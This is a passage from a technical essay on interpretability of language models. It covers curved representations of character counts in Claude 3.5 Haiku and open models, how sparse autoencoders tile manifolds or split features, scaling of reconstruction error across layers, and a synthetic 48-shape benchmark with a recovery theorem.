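The same shape appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. Waves also fit the real curve fairly well. They explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. The shortfall is unsurprising because plain waves do not widen along the line.

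Karkada and colleagues derived similar waves from the statistics of training text. The two explanations are compatible, but the capacity explanation also predicts that a sharper representation should ring more. In Haiku, the similarity peaks narrow from layer 0 to layer 3, and the secondary peaks grow.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Gurnee and colleagues first described the model's character counting in terms of features. They drew an attribution graph, which maps how strongly features excite or inhibit one another on a given prompt. On newline tokens, they found features for the width of the line just finished. A feature for a previous line of 40–60 characters and one for a current count of 35–50 together activate a feature for being close to the limit. Later in the model, this feature and one for the planned word "aluminum" together activate a feature that predicts a newline.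 This newline feature is active only when the next word is too long for the space left. Other features suppress the newline when the word just fits.

In geometric terms, the comparison of count and width is a rotation. An attention head turns the current token's activation into a query and each earlier token's activation into a key, and it draws most heavily on tokens whose keys have a large dot product with the query. Suppose the count i and the width k both lie on a unit circle, at angles ωi and ωk. If the head rotates the count forward by an angle ωε, the dot product is

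cos(ω(k − i − ε))

Within one turn of the circle, the dot product is largest when the space left, k − i, equals ε, whatever the width. If i and k lay on a straight scale instead, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which grows with either number and has no peak at a particular difference.

The measurements fit this account closely. Before the head acts, the probe vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's query and key maps are applied, the best-matched pairs have a similarity of nearly 1, and each pairs a count with a slightly greater width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such structure. The curve's wave-like form matters because it lets a single linear map slide the curve along itself, which is not possible for an arbitrary wiggly curve.

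One head that Gurnee and colleagues examined can't separate all the relevant distances on its own, because it produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. Two other heads in the same layer use different rotations, and their outputs change most where the first head's output is nearly flat. The sum of the three outputs is a curve in two dimensions that separates all the relevant distances.

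The model still has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. At about 90% of its depth, the model represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a plane can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A plane that the researchers fitted to average activations separated real cases with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

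The model also needs several heads to compute the count. In layer 0, each important head's output lies nearly along one ray, and only the sum of these outputs is curved. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough count, which the head corrects for unusually short or long tokens. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

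This account predicted that certain strings could disrupt the model's counting. In records of code changes, "@@" marks a place from which counting might restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum sentence without changing the line's length, those heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters.

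### What the features miss

The feature description is correct, though limited. Up to reconstruction error, the ten activations contain everything in the model's representation of the count, and the attribution graph shows which quantities the model computes and in what order. Gurnee and colleagues also found the mechanism through the feature description. They had first tried to study line breaks with only probes and interventions, but made little progress because they didn't know that the model represents line width separately from the count, or that it does so only on newline tokens.

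But describing the comparison of count and width in terms of features makes it look more complicated than it is. With ten count features and ten width features, a researcher has a hundred pairwise weights to inspect for each attention head involved. The geometric description replaces each head's table of weights with a rotation and an offset. It also explains why several heads are necessary, which would not be obvious from a list of weights.

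Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of interpretation a "complexity tax", which reconstruction error does not measure. They could avoid this work in the line-breaking case because they knew which variable to vary and could label every token with its exact value. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes hard to apply to concepts without an obvious scale. They relied on features alone for the steps that involve the meaning of the next word. They would like methods that find such curves without a researcher naming the variable in advance.

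### Replications in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers have looked for the same curve in open models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) tested several model families on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of the newlines correctly, even at the largest size. The much smaller Pythia-410m reached 64%, and the Gemma 2 models reached 71% to 78%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more than size.

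Where the models could do the task, the average activations formed smooth curves ordered by position. The details differed from Haiku:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Where linear probes find the count best | very early layers | never the first two layers; layers 3 to 18 |
| Variance of the averages | 95% in six components | 94% to 98% in three components (79% for GPT-2) |
| Clearest shape | helix in components 1–3, further twist in 4–6 | helix in components 1–3, less consistent in 4–6 |

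Some of the difference may come from the data, since Sinii and Balagansky used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many. The data probably also determine the pitch of the helix, which is the number of characters in one full turn. The online version of the study by Sinii and Balagansky's company, T-Tech, gives a pitch of 154 to 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three companies trained these models separately, so such similar pitches would be odd if they came from the models themselves. They are close to the 150 characters at which the test documents wrap. Repeating the measurement at a width of 80 would show whether the pitch shrinks with the line.

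Sinii and Balagansky also examined publicly available SAEs for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, ranking features by how much their average activation varied with position. Many of the top features had hill-shaped tuning curves, including one in Llama that peaked near 62 characters and one in Gemma that peaked near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model covered almost the whole line, so Anthropic's crosscoder isn't the only dictionary whose features tile the character count.

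Their evidence that the features preserve the curve is weaker than the evidence from Haiku. They projected the average activations onto the subspace spanned by the selected features, and in Llama and Gemma the projected curve nearly matched the original. This shows that the decoder directions cover the right subspace, but not that the feature activations place each count correctly on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues tested that directly by reconstructing the curve from the feature activations.

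A language model writes a feature's automated label after reading texts that activate the feature. Sinii and Balagansky found that the labels for the character-count features often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in counting. A likely reason is that the activating texts need not share a topic, only a distance from the last newline, which a reader would have to count characters to notice.

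Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble without automated labels. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines and could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known character counts. A tuning curve immediately showed what they couldn't see in the examples, but plotting one requires guessing the variable first.

The probes in these open models show only that the count is present. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the count. Deleting the three components that contain the helix at layer 5 sharply increased the model's line-breaking error at every width tested. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace had little or no effect.

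Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to pull Llama's count representation towards a perfect helix, without training on the model's output. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. This is good evidence that the geometry matters. But when they copied just the three cleaned-up helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore depend on changes outside those three dimensions, so the ideal helix is an incomplete description of what Llama uses to break lines.

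The comparison by rotation appears in another task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length.

To study the geometry, Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model random strings of equal length, from which it had to infer where the next string should end. The target lengths in the heads' keys lie on one curve, and the current positions in their queries lie on a similar one. The two match best when the position equals the target. The researchers identify this as the structure found in Haiku. Two of them had also worked on the Haiku study, so the result is less independent than Sinii and Balagansky's, but it extends the mechanism to a different model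 and a different unit of length.

### How the curve forms during training

None of these studies shows when the curve forms during training, or whether it forms before the model uses it. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text. The model improved abruptly at the same time as an ordered curve for the character count appeared. Deleting the count subspace had no effect early in training, but it increasingly damaged the line-break predictions as the curve approached its final shape.

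During the transition, the updates to the attention weights were low-rank, meaning they changed only a few directions, and the loss surface briefly curved downwards along one direction. Chaudhari interprets this as an escape from a saddle point, a flat region where training stalls until the weights move in a direction that lowers the loss. Starting from smaller weights delayed the transition.

The synthetic text had one fixed line width, so this small model never had to compare its count with a width that varied between documents. Its representation of the count still curved, which suggests that rotating one count against another is not the only reason models learn curved representations of numbers.

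## Wider dictionaries: more tiles or more concepts

An SAE trained on a working model has to divide its features among a huge number of concepts. A wider dictionary can use its extra features to represent rarer concepts that had none before, or to tile the common ones more finely. Both uses lower the loss, so researchers can't tell from a falling loss how the extra features are being used.

### Feature splitting

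In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several widths on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three for base64, and one of 16,384 had many more. The researchers called this *feature splitting*.

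One of the three base64 features preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The tokenizer merges adjacent digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token, and the digit feature raised the probability of digits much less than the letter feature did.

In this example the wider dictionary separated discrete categories, since nothing lies halfway between a letter and a digit. Other splits are harder to classify. A feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose split into narrower ones, including one for machine learning, which predicts words such as "dataset", and one for abstract algebra, which predicts "quotient". These two features could represent separate topics or two regions in a continuous range of technical writing.

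Tiling would also replace one broad feature with several narrow ones whose decoder directions are similar. Inputs that fall between two features could help distinguish tiling from splitting into discrete kinds, since they should be common if the concept is continuous and rare if it is discrete. The boundary between two features could also move from one dictionary to the next if the concept is continuous, but should stay in place if it is discrete. Splitting into kinds ends once every kind has its own feature, but a continuous concept doesn't always keep splitting in wider dictionaries either. The tuning curves for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, were very similar in dictionaries of three sizes.

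Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", and that a smaller dictionary summarizes this set by merging similar features. This is plausible for base64 but less so for a continuous concept, because if every extra tile lowers the loss a little, there is no final set. In a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers still had no clear evidence of "true features", which they found less surprising given feature splitting. They left open whether features are only a useful abstraction.

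### How an ideal SAE would allocate its features

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as the problem of dividing N features among concepts. They adapt a model that Ari Brill published in 2024 to explain how neural networks divide their capacity. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which concept i is present and nᵢ the number of features assigned to it. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the lowest loss that nᵢ features can achieve on that concept, counting both reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The SAE then minimises

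total loss = Σ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

Suppose every concept is discrete. A concept's loss is 1 without a feature and λ, the sparsity penalty, with one, and a second feature doesn't lower it further. The best SAE with N features therefore gives one feature to each of the N most common concepts. The number of concepts with at least one feature, D, then equals N, so the *discovery efficiency*, D/N, is 1. If the frequency of the ith most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), the missing concepts contribute a loss proportional to N^−α. Researchers also see a power law in width when they train wider SAEs.

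Now suppose that every concept is continuous and that the loss on each one falls as n^−β, where n is its number of tiles. If β is small, the loss falls slowly but keeps falling for a long time.

At the best allocation, moving a feature from one concept to another cannot lower the total loss, so one more feature must bring about the same gain wherever it goes. For concept i this gain is about β · pᵢ · nᵢ^−(1+β). Setting it equal across concepts and inserting the frequencies gives

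nᵢ = κ · i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

The constant κ depends on N. The rarest concept that has any features has about one, so κ = D^γ. Adding up the features of all D concepts gives

N = D^γ · (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

The result depends on whether the sum in brackets keeps growing as D increases.

If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows roughly as D^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The powers of D combine to leave

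D ≈ N · (β − α)/(1 + β)

so the number of concepts grows in proportion to the width. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, a wide dictionary has about one concept for every four features.

If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant Z however large D becomes. In that case

D ≈ (N/Z)^((1+β)/(1+α))

and discovery efficiency falls towards zero as the dictionary widens. Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times wider has features for only five times as many concepts. Z is about 2.9, which gives roughly 7,500 concepts for a million features, 38,000 for ten million and 188,000 for 100 million. The most common concept alone takes about a third of the features at every width.

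The total loss falls as N^−α when α < β and as N^−β when β < α. Both are power laws, so the scaling laws that researchers have measured for SAEs are compatible with either regime.

One continuous concept is enough to cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which only the most common concept was continuous and the rest were discrete. When β was well below α, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts.

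The best SAE adds tiles until one more would gain less than a feature for the next discrete concept. At β = 0.05, the two gains balance at about 2.9 million concepts, which leaves 97 million tiles for a single concept. This allocation is reasonable because the next 97 million concepts are so rare that their frequencies add up to only about a thousandth of the first concept's.

The simulation requires the power law to hold far beyond the measured range. Michaud and colleagues found a β of 0.05 on hollow spheres with 100 to 10,000 features, and 97 million is nearly ten thousand times the top of that range. If intensity varies and the loss curves flatten at about two features per dimension, as they did in the same experiments, each concept takes a limited number of features and D is again proportional to N.

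### What the model assumes

The total loss is a sum over concepts only if each feature is active for one concept alone, its decoder direction lies in that concept's subspace, and the subspaces of different concepts are perpendicular.

A model with a few thousand dimensions cannot have millions of perpendicular subspaces, so concepts in superposition have subspaces that overlap. An error on one concept can then add to an error on another or cancel it. The sum may still be a fair approximation if few concepts are active at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

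SAEs also learn features that don't belong to a single concept. In feature absorption, for example, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on some of those words, because more specific features already add its direction to the reconstruction. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping subspaces violate their assumptions, which they make to keep the problem manageable.

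The sum also needs a sparsity penalty that adds up feature by feature, as L1 and L0 penalties do. The derivation doesn't apply directly to a TopK SAE, because the concepts present in an input compete for the same k active features.

Giving every concept the same β is less of a problem than it looks. The simulation shows that the outcome can depend on one common concept whose loss keeps falling, so an average β over all concepts would not be very informative.

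### Evidence from trained SAEs

Which regime a real SAE is in depends on α and β. Michaud and colleagues tried to estimate α in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. They ranked features by how often each was active and measured how fast the frequency fell between the 100th and the 10,000th feature. The slope on logarithmic axes was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and −0.57 for one with about 32,000.

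They say that if each feature corresponded to one concept, these slopes would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a slip, because the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), which would make α about −0.26 and −0.43 for the measured slopes. Both values are below any positive β, so taken at face value they would put the SAEs in the harmless regime.

But the slopes are poor evidence for either regime. Tiling divides a common concept's activity among many features, each active less often, which flattens the frequency curve. A shallow slope could therefore result from tiling. Michaud and colleagues themselves warn that tiling, absorption and features for combinations of concepts could all distort the relationship.

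Their other estimate, which they call highly speculative, comes from the scaling laws of language models. If a model's own loss falls with size because larger models learn rarer concepts, the exponent of that law should equal α. Published values range from 0.07 to 0.34. With β at 0.05, the consequences vary a good deal over the values proposed for α:

| α | Exponent of D | Increase in concepts from ten times as many features |
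|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 9.6 times |
| 0.34 | 0.78 | 6.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 5.0 times |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 4.1 times |

At α = 0.07 an SAE is formally in the pathological regime, but the lost efficiency would hardly matter at any practical width.

Decoder directions could provide information about β. If many features tile one low-dimensional manifold, each should have a neighbour that points almost the same way. Michaud and colleagues tested this in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by computing the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. The similarities were well above those of random directions, but few were close to 1. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97.

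Michaud and colleagues examined these pairs in an SAE with about 262,000 features. Every neighbour was dead, meaning it did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live features responded to single digits or single letters. They speculate that the SAE began to tile some manifold during training and that the L0 penalty then eliminated one feature from each pair.

The scarcity of near-duplicates is good evidence against very fine tiling of simple curves. On a circle, neighbouring tiles reach a similarity of 0.97 once there are about 26. But searching for near-duplicates can barely detect tiling in higher dimensions, where tiles have much more room. Ten thousand tiles spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions would be about 34 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.83, and it would take nearly five million to reach 0.97. The search would therefore miss tiling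 on the spheres that took up the most features in the experiments on single shapes.

Michaud and colleagues found more near-duplicates in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. They trained a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and 7,680 features on one of its layers, and a meaningful fraction of the features had a neighbour with very high cosine similarity. The L1 penalty may be the reason, because it is the same whether one feature carries an activation or two identical features split it, whereas an L0 penalty counts both features. Tuning curves could distinguish duplicates from tiles where cosine similarity cannot, because duplicates would be active on the same images and tiles on slightly different ones.

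Michaud and colleagues conclude that they haven't resolved whether SAEs are in the pathological regime, because they know neither the true frequencies of concepts nor the geometry of real manifolds. This seems right, and the problem with the frequency slopes makes α more uncertain than their estimates suggest.

### Scaling and curvature across layers

Gao and colleagues fitted their scaling law for SAEs at a single layer of GPT-4. At a fixed sparsity, it has the form

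error = A · n^−w + B

where n is the number of features, w is the rate at which extra width helps, and B is a floor that remains at any width. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested how this law changes from layer to layer. They measured the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and its larger sibling, Gemma 2 9B.

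Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, about 16,000 features and either 65,000 or 128,000, which is too few to estimate a floor. Zaher and colleagues therefore set the floor, B, to zero and estimated the rate, w, at each layer, with about 50 features active per token. The rate was high at the first layer, dropped in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through the model, where it came within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues had found at the same relative depth. At a rate of 0.181, having ten times as many features reduces the error by about a third.

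They compared these rates with four measures of the shape of each layer's activations, using different text for the geometry and for the error:

- Intrinsic dimension, which they estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours.
- Multi-scale curvature, the extra share of variance that escapes a flat local fit when the neighbourhood grows from 30 points to 200.
- Tangent variation, the amount by which the flat fit turns between neighbouring points.
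- Heterogeneity, the variation in estimated intrinsic dimension within a neighbourhood.

Multi-scale curvature predicted w best. On its own, it explained 98% of the variation in w between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. Layers with more curvature gained less from extra width. A line fitted to one model's layers predicted w in the other model almost as well as a line fitted to that other model's layers.

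These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because curvature and w both change smoothly with depth. A flexible curve that uses only the layer's position explains 99% of the variation in w in both models. To test whether geometry adds anything beyond depth, Zaher and colleagues held out about a quarter of the layers at a time, in contiguous blocks, and also dropped the layers next to each block. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together still explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The curves based on depth did badly, and nearly all were worse than guessing the average.

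This favours geometry, but polynomials and splines extrapolate badly, so they were easy to beat. When Zaher and colleagues subtracted the smooth trend in depth, geometry could not predict what was left, although that was only about 1% of the variation and mostly noise.

It is also unclear whether the curvature measure detects curved concepts, because it describes the whole cloud of activations at a layer, which mixes many concepts. Even if every concept were a straight ray, a larger neighbourhood would probably include points with different combinations of active concepts, so a flat fit would miss more of the variance. Noise can have a similar effect. A 20-dimensional fit captures most of the variance in 30 points of pure noise, because 30 points can vary in at most 30 directions, but it misses far more of the variance in 200 points.

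Gemma Scope has SAEs of enough different widths to estimate the floor B at three layers of each model. Within each model, ranking the layers from highest to lowest gives the same order for the floor, curvature and intrinsic dimension. A random order of three layers would match in both models one time in 36, so this is suggestive at best. Insufficient training could also look like a floor. Zaher and colleagues estimate that the widest SAEs, with about a million features, received about a quarter of the training data they needed to converge.

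Zaher and colleagues interpret the floor as a "geometric wall". A sparse code reconstructs each point from a flat patch spanned by its few active features, but a curved manifold bends away from that patch. They argue that when k is too small to cover the directions in which the manifold bends, some error remains even with infinitely many features.

The circle calculation contradicts the strict form of this claim. With only one tile active at a time, the error on a circle falls as 1/n² and approaches zero, because a sufficiently wide dictionary has a feature pointing almost exactly at every point. The error also approaches zero for any smooth shape, provided the encoder picks the right tile, but it falls only as about n^(−2/d), where d is the shape's intrinsic dimension. Zaher and colleagues estimate that d is roughly 15 to 26 at the six layers. At d = 20, halving the error takes about a thousand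 times as many features, so over the widths anyone has trained, it would be hard to distinguish from an error that had stopped falling.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about curvature than the comparison between layers. Zaher and colleagues generated 150 synthetic shapes in 128 dimensions and varied their intrinsic dimension and curvature independently. They then trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 features on each shape. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat shapes almost perfectly. Among curved shapes with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7, the two properties had different effects:

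| Share of variation explained by | Rate w | Error at 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension alone | 82% | 23% |
| Curvature alone | 9% | 51% |

So for the synthetic shapes, curvature makes reconstruction harder at a given width but has little effect on how quickly it improves as features are added. In Gemma, however, curvature was the best predictor of w. Zaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the floor they had to ignore at most layers, since a high floor makes the fitted slope shallower. Their explanation is plausible, and the synthetic result also fits the tiling arithmetic, in which intrinsic dimension sets the exponent and curvature changes only the constant factor.

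## Forty-eight synthetic shapes with known geometry

Zaher and colleagues trained each of their synthetic SAEs on a single shape, but an SAE for a language model also has to separate the concepts combined in each activation. Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark for this harder problem. Each sample is the sum of points from four shapes with known geometry. They kept the data and dictionary size fixed and varied the sparsity budget k, so differences between the codes should come from the budget.

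### Capture, shattering and dilution defined

Let kₘ be a manifold's embedding dimension, which is 2 for a circle. In the definition that Bhalla and colleagues give, an SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if it has a fixed set S of at most kₘ features such that, for every point x on the manifold,

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)·dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the features i in S

where zᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. The set S has to be the same for every point. An SAE that reconstructs each point accurately from a different pair of features does not capture the circle.

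An SAE that devotes more than kₘ features to a manifold can tile it instead. In shattering, different points activate sets of features that hardly overlap. Each feature responds to its own patch, so a larger manifold needs more features even if its embedding dimension stays the same. In dilution, several features are active at every point, and neighbouring points share most of them. The total number of features is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

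Bhalla and colleagues also give a test that uses only the activations. They fit an Ising model, which assigns each pair of features a positive coupling if the two tend to be active together and a negative one if they exclude each other. The signed cohesion of a group G is then

ρ(G) = (positive pairs − negative pairs) / all pairs

and the test compares it with a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

| Form | Size of the group | Signed cohesion |
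|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | about kₘ | τ or more |
| Shattering | much larger than kₘ | −τ or less |
| Dilution | much larger than kₘ | between −τ and τ |

The result depends heavily on τ, as the ideal codes for a circle show. Suppose the circle is absent from most samples. The compact code has four features, which point right, left, up and down. The features in each of the two opposite pairs exclude each other, while those in the other four pairs are often active together, so ρ is 0.33. A code of eight tiles with two neighbours active has eight positive pairs and 20 negative ones, so ρ is −0.43. For 24 such tiles, ρ is −0.83. With τ at 0.5, the 24 tiles count as shattered, but the eight tiles and the compact code both have the cohesion of a diluted code.

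### The recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a low reconstruction error is enough for compact capture. The theorem concerns a manifold in a flat subspace of dimension kₘ. It assumes that the dictionary already contains kₘ features whose decoder directions span exactly this subspace. It also assumes that no two decoder directions in the dictionary are too similar. Their *coherence* μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of them, must satisfy

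μ < 1/(2kₘ − 1)

If the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ, an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold at a precision of at most a constant times λ.

The proof compares two codes for the same point. One is the exact code c*, which uses only the kₘ features of the group. The other is the code z, which reconstructs the point to within λ. The difference between the codes, δ = z − c*, therefore satisfies ‖Dδ‖ ≤ λ. The coherence condition makes any 2kₘ decoder directions linearly independent, so two codes with at most kₘ active features each can produce nearly the same vector only if they are nearly the same code. This limits how much activation z can give to features outside the group:

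outside activation ≤ C·λ / (1 − (2kₘ − 1)μ)

where C depends only on μ and kₘ. Every decoder direction has length one, so removing the outside features changes the reconstruction by at most their total activation. The group alone therefore reconstructs the point with an error of at most this amount plus λ.

The independence argument does not cover codes with many more active features. A dictionary with more features than dimensions can build the same vector in many ways, so an SAE with a large budget could reconstruct the manifold perfectly using features outside the group. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that orthogonal matching pursuit computes the code. This algorithm adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that best matches the part of the input not yet reconstructed, and readjusts all the coefficients after each addition.

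### What the theorem leaves out

For a circle, the theorem requires a coherence below 1/3, so the angle between any two decoder directions must be between 70.5 and 109.5 degrees. Neighbours in a 24-feature tiling are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Even three features in the circle's plane would violate the condition, because at least two of them would have an absolute cosine similarity of 0.5 or more. The theorem therefore assumes that there is no tiling. It describes what follows once training has produced a compact dictionary, but gives no reason to expect that training will produce one.

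The theorem also allows negative coefficients, which SAEs do not have. Two features with non-negative activations can reach only the points in the wedge between their decoder directions, so they cannot reconstruct a whole circle centred on the origin. That takes at least three features, but the circle's plane has only two dimensions, so any such code breaks the coherence condition. The four-feature code has a coherence of 1, because "right" and "left" are exact opposites. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, give the same reason for allowing negative activations in the featurizers they designed for manifolds.

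Bhalla and colleagues absorb the circle's position into the SAE's learned offset. Two features are then enough, as in the circle calculation, but both have to stay active whenever the circle is absent. In the benchmark, each shape is absent from 11 samples in 12. Using this approach for all 48 shapes would keep well over 100 features active on every sample, while the largest budget was 25. Their formula for the benchmark SAEs also has no offset.

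The theorem considers one manifold at a time, but each sample in the benchmark contains four. If the four shapes together span ten or eleven dimensions, the same condition requires a coherence of about 0.05. A standard result called the Welch bound shows that no set of 512 directions in 128 dimensions can have a coherence below 0.077. No dictionary of the benchmark's size therefore meets the condition, and the theorem does not guarantee that an SAE will capture the shapes. An SAE may still capture them, because coherence conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and sparse recovery often works even when such conditions are far from met.

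A trained encoder is also much simpler than matching pursuit. It scores every feature once, with a linear map, and a TopK encoder keeps the k highest-scoring features even if they duplicate one another. If several features point in nearly the same direction, an input in that direction can activate all of them. Matching pursuit would usually pick one of them, then choose the next feature to fit what the first left unexplained.

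Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the trained encoder and the ideal decoder. Hindupur and colleagues argue more generally that the encoder restricts which concepts an SAE can detect. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* describes the encoder as projecting its input onto a constraint set that differs between architectures. Two SAEs could therefore learn equally good decoder directions and still represent the same circle differently.

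### The benchmark

The benchmark has eight types of shape:

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Line segment | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 |
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 3 |
| Torus | 2 | 4 |

Each type has six variants, which makes 48 shapes. The circles, for instance, have radii from 0.5 to 3, and the helices have different pitches. Bhalla and colleagues centred every shape on the origin and rescaled it so that the root-mean-square length of its points was 1. Otherwise the SAE would have used most of its capacity on the largest shapes and treated the smallest ones as noise.

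This rescaling also makes circles that differ only in radius identical, and it does the same to spheres, disks and segments. The six circles still lie in different subspaces, but the benchmark contains at most 28 distinct geometries.

To make one sample, Bhalla and colleagues chose four of the 48 shapes at random and picked a point uniformly on each. They mapped each point into the 128-dimensional space with that shape's own random orthonormal map, summed the four vectors, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001. They generated two million samples for training and another million for evaluation. Each shape appears in about one in 12 samples, or about 83,000 of the evaluation samples.

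They trained one TopK SAE with 512 features for each budget k = 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 20 and 25. The loss combined the absolute reconstruction error with a term that revives features that never activate, and it had no sparsity penalty.

These SAEs could have used a compact code. The embedding dimensions of the eight types add up to 21, so those of all 48 shapes add up to 126. Because this is less than 128, the shapes are not in superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it, although their random subspaces do overlap. One linear map could therefore recover every shape's coordinates without interference. With two features per coordinate, one for positive and one for negative values, 252 of the 512 features would be enough.

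In a compact code, each shape present uses about as many active features as it has embedding dimensions. Four shapes need 10.5 active features on average, and the maximum is 16, when all four are tori. At k = 16 or above, the code could therefore reconstruct every sample almost exactly.

### Three measurements of form

The main measurement, restricted R², tests the definition of capture directly. For a given shape, it takes the following steps:

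1. Run the SAE on the evaluation samples and keep those that contain the shape. The samples still contain three other shapes.
2. Find the decoder direction that explains the most variance in the shape's true contribution to these samples.
3. Subtract what this direction explains, find the direction that explains the most of the remainder, and repeat until n features have been chosen.
4. Set all other activations to zero and decode.
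5. Compute the share of variance in the shape's true contribution that this partial reconstruction explains.

Bhalla and colleagues vary n from two below the embedding dimension to two above it, with a minimum of 1. They take a restricted R² near 1 at n = kₘ as the sign of compact capture. On a centred circle, an SAE without an offset cannot reach this value, because two non-negative features explain at most 75% of the variance, or 50% if they are perpendicular. With n = 4 the compact code can reach 1, but the selection may not find all four features. After it chooses "right" and "up", almost no variance remains to guide it to "left" and "down".

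*Support size* is the number of features that are active on at least 10% of the samples containing a shape. Before counting, Bhalla and colleagues discard each feature's activations below the 10th percentile of its nonzero values, and they require a feature to be active on at least 30 points. The 10% threshold excludes features that belong to other shapes, because each other shape is present in only 6.4% of the samples, but it also excludes fine tiles. If only one tile is active at a time, at most ten can pass the threshold, and with 24 equal tiles none would.

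*Receptive-field spread* measures how much of a shape a feature covers. For each feature in the support, Bhalla and colleagues compute the average distance between the points where it is active. They take the median over the features and divide it by the average distance between points on the whole shape. A spread near 0 means each feature responds to a tight cluster of points, and a spread of 1 means each is active uniformly across the shape.

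No single measurement separates the three forms. The values below come from trigonometry for ideal codes on a circle, with the n best features chosen and no filter for weak activations.

| Code | Restricted R², n = 2 | Restricted R², n = 4 | Support size | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, 4 features, 2 active | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Shattered, 8 tiles, 1 active | 0.24 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.20 |
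| Shattered, 24 tiles, 1 active | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0 | none to measure |
| Diluted, 24 broad features, 12 active | 0.15 | 0.31 | 24 | 0.73 |

Every feature covers half the circle in both the compact and diluted codes, so the two have the same spread, but their support sizes differ sixfold. Eight tiles have a small spread, which distinguishes them from both codes. Restricted R² is highest for the compact code but doesn't distinguish coarse dilution from fine shattering.

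### What happens as the budget grows

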